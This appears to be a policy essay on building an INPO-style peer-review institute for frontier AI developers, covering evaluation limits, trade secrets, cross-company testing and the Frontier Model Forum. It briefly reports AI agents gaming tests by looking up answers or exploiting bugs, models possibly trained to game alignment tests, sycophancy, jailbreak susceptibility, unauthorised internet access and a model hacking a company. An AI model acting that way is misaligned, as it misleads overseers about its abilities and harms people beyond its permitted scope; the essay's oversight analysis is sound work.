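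Researchers also often leave out how uncertain their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI tests, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This matters in safety testing because a model that fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 50 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

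Even that calculation assumes the test is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results depend heavily on the examples and wording used, which makes it hard to prove that a model can't do something dangerous. Many models' training data may also include test questions, and most developers don't track or disclose this. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites cases of AI agents looking up answers online or exploiting bugs in the test.

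A developer can also retrain a model or give it new tools after the reviewers leave, so a favourable finding may be a poor guide to the product on sale three months later.

The most serious objection to common criteria is that they could make weak practice look acceptable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of models whose weights anyone can download. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed testing standards, and most met none. Criteria based on what the developers of these models commonly do would require very little of them.

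*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't have one. It also cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, where important safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures. An institute could encourage the same complacency if members treated a good review as proof that they were safe.

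### Starting with how developers work

Supporters of peer review can answer that INPO didn't begin with a finished system either. Its single-number grade, for example, grew out of a workshop held more than three years after its founding. But reactors changed slowly, so a lesson from one visit was still useful at the next. An AI institute would have to revise its criteria much more often, perhaps by giving each one an expiry date. Otherwise they could go out of date, as the American government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants did. According to the RAND paper, the government left that guidance unrevised for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

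*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* reasonably argues that a test only needs to be a useful proxy, and that even a saturated one can show how reliably a model works. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including repeated attempts, comparisons with people and monitoring after release. Reviewers could ask whether a developer had done this, and would not have to certify the model themselves.

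An institute can review how a developer works before anyone can certify its models, and this is the best reply to the sceptics. Reviewing processes suits the present state of knowledge because the frameworks offer most to build on in governance. It also partly solves the problem of changing models, because a sound procedure for approving releases should outlast any one model. Nguyen and colleagues favour certifying processes for much the same reason.

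Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, certifying members' management systems had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. This suggests that reviewers of AI developers should not rely too heavily on assessing management systems. They would need to follow particular decisions to their results. If a test had revealed a dangerous ability, for example, they would ask what the company changed and whether the problem came back.

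The evidence supports starting reviews with how developers control access to model weights, report incidents and make release decisions. Reviewers could also check how developers test for dangerous capabilities and unintended goals, but they should not yet grade developers on whether the models are safe. Early reviews could produce findings and corrections without an overall score.

The institute could then test its own criteria. Two teams would rate the same evidence without seeing each other's scores, and the institute would rewrite any criterion they often disagreed on. A year later, it would check whether developers with poor ratings had suffered more near misses, after allowing for how closely each one monitored its models. With only five or six members, it would need several years of results to trust any pattern it found.

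## How visiting reviewers could see a rival's work without taking its secrets

Good review criteria are little use if a developer won't show reviewers the evidence. Much of that evidence is close to trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. An AI developer's most valuable secrets include its training methods, and some of these are simple enough to remember. If a developer spent $50 million finding out that a promising method doesn't work, a visiting engineer who heard about it could save a rival the same amount without copying any files.

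When most nuclear utilities served separate territories, they hardly had this problem, but some now compete. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *United States of America Tenth National Report*, members may not use what they learn through INPO to gain a competitive advantage, and data on power markets stay private.

The companies now designing new reactors compete on technology, so INPO's problem with them is closer to the one facing AI developers. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that the organization was drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of these companies just to be able to talk with them.

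### What both sides gain from loaned staff

INPO has about 305 permanent employees and roughly 70 on loan, according to its chapter. Place gave slightly lower figures in January 2026. Loaned and liaison staff make up about a third of INPO's technical workforce.

INPO gets people who know how plants currently work, and the utility gets back an employee with more training and experience. Peers who join a single visit also learn how other stations approach problems. INPO also lends a few of its permanent employees to utilities. Place was a vice president at Xcel Energy on such a loan.

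The main benefit of this arrangement for utilities is that their staff come home knowing how other companies solve problems. An AI developer would see this as the main danger, because no developer wants a competitor's engineers to learn how it solves problems.

### What reviewers would need to see

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the information auditors use into structural, procedural, operational and technical. The main risk in sharing structural information is embarrassment, and hiding it would make a review of governance superficial, so the paper favours unrestricted access to it. Technical information carries the highest security risk, but auditors can't vouch for a model without it. The paper is about a company's own auditors, and the risk would be greater with a competitor's staff.

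The table applies the same reasoning to four subjects of a peer review. The entries are suggestions, since no developer has agreed to such a list.

| Subject | What reviewers would need | What could reveal valuable methods or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Access lists, copying logs, results of simulated thefts | File sizes, the design of the computing clusters |
| Safety testing | Results, the model's full output, limits set in advance | Hidden reasoning, private tests, training data |
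| Incident records | Alerts, a timeline, the repairs that followed | The experiment the model was working on |
| Decisions to release | Dates, minutes, objections, who could have delayed the launch | Few methods, but launch plans and prices, which antitrust law treats as sensitive |

Even a small detail like file size can reveal how many learned numbers a model contains, which many developers keep secret. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and each number took up one byte, the model would have about two trillion of them. Reviewers don't need to know a file's size to check who can copy it.

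Safety testing is much harder to review without exposing secrets. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when developers report results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught their models to game those tests. To find out, a reviewer would have to compare the tests with the training data and the behaviour the developer rewarded, which are among the things a developer would least like a competitor to see.

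### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to choose visitors carefully. A security engineer or release manager could inspect access controls, incident records and launch decisions, and would be less likely than a training researcher to recognise a new training method or know how to use it. But their lack of training expertise would also make them worse at spotting dangerous training.

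*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. Under such a rule, an engineer on loan as a reviewer would stay off competing work for a while after returning to their employer. If a training method lost half its competitive value every six months, it would lose three-quarters of that value during a one-year wait.

But an engineer who spent 18 months on loan and then waited a year would be away from frontier research for two and a half years. Few of the best researchers would agree to that, and those who did would become less useful as reviewers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one specialist away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million, which gives some idea of what they might give up. The wait would also be hard to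 enforce in California, where courts generally won't uphold agreements not to work for a competitor. A peer on a single two-week visit might need only a short wait, limited to the subject of the visit.

**Permanent reviewers.** An institute could avoid most of these problems by having its own employees do the sensitive work, but they would fall behind current practice, as private verifiers would. INPO sends permanent staff to work for its members, which would be risky in AI because one of them might have seen every developer's secrets.

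*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This would stop them from taking files away, but they could still remember what they read. Without copies, they would also find it harder to compare developers or check a disputed finding later. The institute could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, a short code that doesn't disclose the contents but would let a second team on a later visit confirm that the developer hadn't changed them.

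**Neutral redaction.** An editor who works for neither company could remove training methods from documents before a competitor's engineer reads them. The developer would mark the passages it wanted to hide and give reasons, and the editor would decide which to remove. An editor who didn't understand the technology might remove evidence of a safety problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but a summary can leave out an important detail, and reviewers should be especially wary if the developer's own model wrote it.

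It matters a lot who has the final say over a reviewer's report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Both companies have real secrets to protect, but control over the reports would also let them remove embarrassing findings.

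Reviewers could report that a company's safety team had no way to stop a launch, and leave out any description of the model or how the company trained it. Most findings about management would lose little without these details. Technical lessons would lose more, because other developers often can't fix a problem in their own training without knowing how it arose. Leaving out the company's name, as INPO does, wouldn't help much, because with five or six developers everyone would probably guess which one a lesson came from.

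Cotra's broader objection is that nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on judgments they can't examine. An institute would meet part of this objection if all its members could see the reasoning behind a finding, but the public would still have to trust the institute.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Interest in checking on competitors predates the current proposals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) listed among its motivating questions how an AI developer could verify that its competitors weren't cutting corners. Its recommendations included research into third-party auditing and more sharing of information about incidents.

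In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took a more direct approach, each running its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) explains that it used a public API, the connection through which software sends requests to a model, and that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

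OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

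Anthropic's tests found more alarming behaviour. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were relatively willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI's o3 did best, and neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, was also a problem.

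The exercise showed that competitors can test one another and publish unflattering results. OpenAI found Anthropic's tests of unusual subjects such as whistleblowing useful, which supports Felstead's argument that joint testing can expose a developer's blind spots. But the results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better. Some of OpenAI's test conversations also came from people who had been looking for weaknesses in particular models, and OpenAI replayed them on the others.

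The testing was also very different from an INPO visit. The testers learned how the models behaved, but they didn't inspect how either company protected its weights, handled incidents or decided to release a model. The models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their launch. Neither company had to give the other a plan for correcting problems, although OpenAI compared Anthropic's findings with its own research priorities.

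Even this level of cooperation was fragile. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. A peer-review institute would need an agreement that prevented commercial disputes from ending a review.

### A closer look inside Anthropic

By September 2026, leading AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn partly answers that question.

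METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

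Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR could disclose that there had been cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and an institute could easily do the same.

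METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This gives stronger support than the 2025 exercise did to the idea that reviewers can see secrets, keep them and still reach an independent conclusion.

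But METR doesn't sell AI models. Anthropic's reason for the cuts would apply much more strongly to a reviewer on loan from OpenAI or Google, who probably wouldn't have seen the data at all. An institute could divide its team so that permanent staff read anything that revealed training methods, while peers from other developers examined access controls, incidents and release decisions.

The drawback is that the people who knew most about training would be outside the room. Permanent staff could still ask them general questions, such as whether they would worry about a company that used its safety tests for training.

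### Spies, shares and job offers

An institute that kept detailed findings on five developers would attract spies. A single break-in could reveal which alarms each company had ignored and which weaknesses it hadn't fixed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns that wider access to model weights or training systems could lead to catastrophic misuse or threaten national security. Reviewers shouldn't need their own copy of the weights, and they could leave most of their notes in a locked system at the developer's site. The institute would then hold only ratings and a list of unfinished corrections, but this would make it harder to spot the same problem at several companies.

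A spy could also join as a reviewer, so the institute would need background checks and a record of everything each reviewer opened. INPO has had to limit what it shares abroad because of American export controls, and foreign developers that wanted to join an AI institute might face similar restrictions.

Reviewers' financial interests are another problem, since AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose a loaned engineer owns $4 million of shares in their employer, and a harsh review delays a competitor's model and raises the value of those shares by 2 per cent. The engineer gains $80,000. An engineer who hopes to work for the company under review has an incentive to be lenient.

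*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, which would at least let the institute avoid assigning reviewers where they have an obvious conflict. It would be better for reviewers to sell their shares, but employees of private companies often can't do so freely. The institute could also leave the final grade to a permanent employee who owns no shares in any member company, and bar reviewers from taking a job with a company for a year after inspecting it.

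Hiring permanent staff from the existing non-profit evaluators would bring a different complaint. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of these groups for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. A developer could use such ties to dismiss a finding it disliked, even though they don't show that the finding is wrong.

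Strict rules would also leave few eligible reviewers. If there were five members, an engineer who worked for one, had recently left another and was applying to a third could inspect only the other two. The institute might have to let that engineer examine narrow subjects, such as incident reporting, at the former employer, accompanied by a colleague who had never worked there.

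## Whether the Frontier Model Forum could become the institute

Before the first visit, members of a peer-review institute would need to agree on how to handle confidential information. Six frontier developers already have such an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members, so it is far from being an INPO, but adding those functions might be easier than starting a new body.

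### What the Forum is

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. Its US tax status is 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations and similar business groups. Members' fees fund it, an executive director runs it, and a board of members' representatives oversees it (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). It has three mandates: to identify good practice and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information.

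According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must show that they can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, publish guidelines for managing the risks, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Forum also asks for evidence that an applicant's safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. A peer reviewer would ask for much the same evidence, but would then check whether anyone had tried to delay a particular release. The page doesn't mention any later check that members still meet the conditions.

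The Forum is small. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which gives no staff numbers. INPO's budget was several times larger even in 1980.

Money need not be the main obstacle, though. Suppose the Forum reviewed each of its six members once a year, and each review took 12 reviewers five weeks. That would be 360 weeks of work, or about seven and a half full-time jobs. If each job cost $1 million a year, roughly the market salary for a good AI engineer, the reviews would cost $7.5 million a year. This is two and a half times the Forum's 2025 revenue, but it comes to $1.25 million per member, a small expense for companies of this size.

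Most of the Forum's published work is guidance. One series of technical reports explains how to put a developer's safety framework into practice, including how to assess a model's capabilities, set risk thresholds and use outside assessors. A shorter paper from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another, on biological safety tests, sorts the results into those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves. An institute could use a similar scheme for its findings.

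The Forum has five workstreams, on biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems, safety frameworks and nuclear threats. The nuclear workstream deals with people who might misuse AI to cause nuclear or radiological harm, for instance by targeting sites that process radioactive material, according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page. It has no connection with INPO.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that its founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. These grants are useful, but members would find it much more awkward to let outsiders examine how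 they use such tests than to pay outsiders to build them.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into a model; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make weapons or to act on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information, all related to safety or security.

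The public examples are rather general. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members have also used the agreement to write guidance and assemble test data on prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't described a particular flaw that one member fixed because another shared information.

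The most specific example is from April 2026, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' outputs without permission. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a real danger, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if it were safe. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would share embarrassing information.

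INPO's exchange also covers human and organisational failures, which the Forum's three categories mostly leave out. A member could share a new jailbreak without mentioning that its staff had ignored the first three reports of it. The unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, would probably have counted as a capability of concern, but under a voluntary agreement a company can decide that an odd event isn't worth mentioning.

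The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it. It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. INPO keeps its reports confidential for a similar reason. The argument is sound for minor events, but a developer could use it to justify keeping a serious one from the authorities.

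### The Forum's functions and INPO's

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the Forum's published mandates and its summary of the sharing agreement.

| Function | INPO | The Forum now | What the Forum would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared criteria | Written criteria covering 15 areas | Guidance, but no criteria for judging a company | Nothing new; its first mandate covers this |
| Incident exchange | Lessons from events and reviews, including human error | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | A wider agreement that covers failures of management |
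| Site visits | About every two years | None | Consent for a trial; new powers to make visits compulsory |
| Ratings | A grade from 1 to 5 | None | New powers |
| Follow-up | Later teams check the corrections | None | New powers, and permanent staff |
| Sanctions | Pressure from chief executives and the insurer; suspension | None described in public | New powers, and outside backing |
| Independence from advocacy | A separate organisation from the industry's lobby | A policy against lobbying, but a board made up largely of policy staff | A different board |

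The Forum would naturally start by writing criteria. Its guidance explains what a developer could do, and its experts would have to turn that guidance into statements that a visiting reviewer could check. They could begin with the Forum's membership condition about delaying releases.

Two willing members could also try a site visit without changing the Forum's constitution, since comparing how they handled a past release is a reasonable way to identify good practice. They would need a separate contract on access and secrecy. Regular visits to all six members, however, would require the companies to give up their right to refuse.

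Rating members would conflict with the present information-sharing agreement, because none of its nine permitted uses covers judging the company that supplied the information. Members might also stop reporting jailbreaks if they suspected that the reports would lower their ratings. The institute would have to keep its reviewers from seeing the shared information or persuade the members to sign new terms.

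Expulsion would be a particularly poor sanction for the Forum to use. An expelled member would stop receiving warnings about jailbreaks and attackers, so its models would become less safe, and the public would bear part of the harm. Losing insurance, as in Trout's plan, would pressure the company without leaving its models more vulnerable.

The safety accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 might help with follow-up. The signatories were four Forum members (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) plus Nvidia and xAI. The Forum's other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. The accord calls for independent audits and for a board-level committee at each company to review reports on its internal controls. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the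 accord. But a peer reviewer could still sensibly send its findings to such a committee, which could ask six months later whether managers had acted on them.

### Keeping reviewers apart from lobbyists

American nuclear companies lobby through a trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which is separate from INPO. The same companies pay for both, so INPO still isn't independent of the industry, but its reviewers don't work for an organisation whose job is to persuade Congress that nuclear power is safe. The oil industry instead put its Center for Offshore Safety inside API, its main lobbying group.

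The Forum is in a better position than API was. Its tax status would allow it to lobby, but it has a policy against doing so, and Meserole promised the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. Avoiding advocacy is still hard. The same testimony included a recommendation, very mild by API's standards, that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones, and the Forum runs one of the existing channels.

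The Forum's board is more of a problem. According to the annual report, its members include Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs usually spend much of their time dealing with governments. They would quickly see how a critical finding might look in Congress, but they probably couldn't order a research team to change its tests. INPO's board consists of chief executives, who have the authority to get problems fixed.

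Outsiders were also supposed to have some influence. The founders planned an advisory board whose members would have a range of backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page. A 2024 version of its *Our mission* page still included plans for a board with members from academia and civil society, but the current version doesn't mention one.

### Whether to build on it

Meserole argues that building on trusted relationships is quicker and more effective than setting up new institutions. He was talking about sharing information on cyber threats, but the point also applies to peer review. The Forum's members took 20 months after the founding announcement to sign a sharing agreement. They also developed legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and a new body would have to repeat some of that work.

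Those 20 months can also count against the Forum. If six competitors took that long to agree on sharing jailbreaks, they could take much longer to agree on grading each other. The Forum would inspect the companies that control it, and if its board needs unanimity for major changes, one reluctant member could block the reviews. INPO's members control it too, but they also answer to the NRC and an insurer.

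As a reasonable compromise, the Forum could help found a separate review organisation, contributing its guidance and its experience with confidentiality agreements. The new organisation would have its own staff and records, and its board would include the developers' chief executives and some independent experts. This would follow the National Academies' advice to the oil industry about separating its safety centre from API, and it would leave the sharing agreement unchanged.

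### What SAFA would leave for the Forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's four founders, apparently prefer to create a new body. No published account of SAFA gives the companies' own reason for bypassing the Forum. Li comes closest, describing SAFA as a body with more power to get things done that could take part directly in testing.

One plausible explanation is that three companies can agree faster than six, and Meta, whose chief executive opposed the White House's earlier plan, has a seat on the Forum's board. That doesn't explain why Microsoft is missing from the reports, since its chief executive endorsed the proposal SAFA grew out of. The founders may also want better-known leaders. According to Li, the people they have discussed for these roles include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, whereas few people outside AI policy would recognise anyone on the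 Forum's board.

If SAFA opens as planned, it will take over much of the Forum's work on standards, and the same companies' experts could draft similar documents for both. The Forum would still have its grants and its sharing agreement, which also covers Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A good reason to leave that agreement with the Forum is that companies would be careful about what they told SAFA, which is expected to write rules for reporting incidents and to decide who is qualified to audit developers. The Forum has no such authority over its members, so it is a safer place to admit a near miss.

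For the same reason, the Forum might be the better host for a first trial of peer review. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and each could send two or three engineers to examine how the other handled one past release. They wouldn't have to wait for SAFA to settle its membership or penalties.

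## Who would join, and what to do about developers that stay out

Two willing companies could try peer review without deciding who else belongs. A permanent institute would need a membership rule, and each obvious rule has gaps.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

A computing threshold covers any company that trains a model with more than a set number of calculations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶, or 100 trillion trillion. The rule is easy to apply but goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then three years from now a developer could match today's models with an eighth of the calculations and stay below the threshold.

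SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies, but revenue reflects what a developer can afford rather than how dangerous its models are. A developer that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt from those duties.

Tested capability is the closest measure of the danger itself. According to Li Jia, SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. Its founders would then write the tests that determine which of their rivals face scrutiny.

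The Frontier Model Forum admits members by application, which works much like an invitation and lets the Forum ask for evidence of good safety practice. But a strict entry test could keep out the companies that most need reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A milder test would require only a published safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, although twenty had promised to. The twelve included Meta, xAI and Nvidia but no Chinese company.

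The table applies the four rules to particular developers. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which many sources still call xAI. Nous Research is included as an example of a small developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The invitation column follows the Forum's current membership, and Meta's capability entry comes from Li Jia. The other entries are judgements.

| Developer | Computing | Tested capability | Revenue | Invitation |
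|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | In | In | In | In |
| Meta | In | Reportedly out at first | In | In |
| SpaceXAI | In | Depends on the threshold | In | Out |
| Nous Research | Out | Out, unless it adapts a powerful model | Out | Out |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Depends on the threshold | Unclear | Out |

Li Jia writes that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though its standards could apply to them once their models reached the threshold. But Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company in August 2026. If the threshold excludes a model that can do that, it is probably too high.

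Tested capability is still the best of the four rules, with computing power as a simple first screen. Any developer that uses more than a modest amount of computing power would take the tests, as would anyone who adapts a model that has already crossed the capability threshold.

### What a holdout avoids, and what it can undo

A developer that stays outside avoids paying dues, keeps competitors' engineers away from its work and, if reviews take place before release, can launch while members wait. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as arguing that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead.

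INPO's reviews don't delay its members' work, because a reactor can keep running while reviewers inspect it. An AI institute could avoid most of the delay by reviewing past releases, but it would then find some mistakes only after the public had the model.

A developer that stays out can still have an accident that hurts everyone. If five members each had a 3 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and a careless sixth developer outside the institute had a 9 per cent chance, the chance of at least one accident would be about 22 per cent. If peer review halved the members' risk, that would fall to about 16 per cent. If the sixth developer also joined and halved its risk, it would fall to about 11 per cent. The institute would therefore reduce the overall risk without the sixth developer, but it would miss the company where a review would help most.

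One developer's refusal to join could also lead members to leave one after another. One member might stay only if every rival joins, a second only if no more than one developer is outside, and a third only if no more than two are. The refusal would then cause the first member to leave, which would cause the second to leave, and then the third.

### Reactor start-ups outside INPO

The nuclear industry faces a version of this problem now. When Camacho contacted the nine companies in the federal pilot programme in April 2026, only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for suppliers.

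None of the other eight companies refused outright. Oklo hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but didn't commit. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics didn't reply.

Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said it was too early to commit to INPO before the company knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors raises questions. Aalo would use INPO's practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said these companies are trying to make money, and that newcomers that haven't seen INPO's benefits tend to regard it as more red tape.

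Jeff Place of INPO replied that the whole industry is at risk if the nuclear community doesn't come together, and that working with INPO brings costs down. INPO had 11 companies in its supplier programme, had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more, and had begun talking to another five. It has also invited newcomers onto an advisory committee where they can influence how INPO supports them. Some newcomers want INPO's help with training because they plan to run their own plants instead of selling reactors to utilities.

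INPO can wait, since many of these reactor companies have only designs and are years from generating electricity, but an AI start-up could release a dangerous model within months of its founding. Aalo's reason for waiting is also relevant to AI, because developers will find it hard to judge a voluntary body until they know what the law will require.

### How the AI companies line up

SAFA's founders are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-known opponents of a body with government backing are Zuckerberg, Huang and Sacks. Musk's position is less clear. He called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, but according to Semafor, he had earlier joined Zuckerberg and Sacks in persuading the White House to put an AI oversight order on hold. OpenAI supported that order, which would not have set up a formal licensing system.

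In mid-August, Zuckerberg raised concerns about a FINRA-style body in a phone call with President Trump, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, which summarizes a Politico report. One of Politico's two anonymous sources, a White House official, said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. The other said he had only wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach, and that Trump had placed the call.

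Sacks would prefer something like the Motion Picture Association, which runs America's voluntary film ratings, and said that Musk agreed. He praised the association for promoting standards that headed off more intrusive government action. Critics of self-regulation fear that it will prevent such action.

Zuckerberg says he worries that one company or government could end up controlling AI. He wants close cooperation between developers and government "rather than a rigid process and review timeline", according to TechCentral.ie, which adds that flexible rules for open models would help Meta compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also resisted binding rules before SAFA. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047 and opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups.

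After the Hugging Face incident, technology companies formed a voluntary alliance called the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists about 120 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir, SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, along with small open-weight groups such as Nous Research and EleutherAI. The list doesn't include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

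The partners plan to build and share open tools for finding and fixing security flaws. They also want policymakers to treat open models as useful for defence. The announcement doesn't mention inspecting members or setting conditions for releasing a model, so the alliance has a different role from SAFA. A company could reasonably join both.

The two camps already overlap. Microsoft is in the alliance, and its chief executive endorsed Hassabis's plan. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed a related industry letter supporting open-weight AI, though Anthropic had not signed by 27 July.

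The September accord also brought Meta and Nvidia together with SAFA's founders. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Zuckerberg instead described the accord as involving internal risk reviews and outside auditors, and did not mention inspections by competitors. Still, his signature suggests that he objects more to compulsion and delay than to outside checks themselves.

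### What could bring holdouts in

| Lever | Who controls it | Use so far | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers, and legislators who could require cover | Used in nuclear power, not in AI | Developers willing to go uninsured |
| Government purchasing | Federal and state agencies | No known use to reward membership | Developers with little government business |
| Cloud access | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies | No known use | Companies with their own data centres |
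| Customers' contracts | Banks, hospitals and other large buyers | No known use | Developers of freely downloaded models |
| Legal duty | Congress and state legislatures | Illinois requires audits, but not membership | Foreign developers with no American business |

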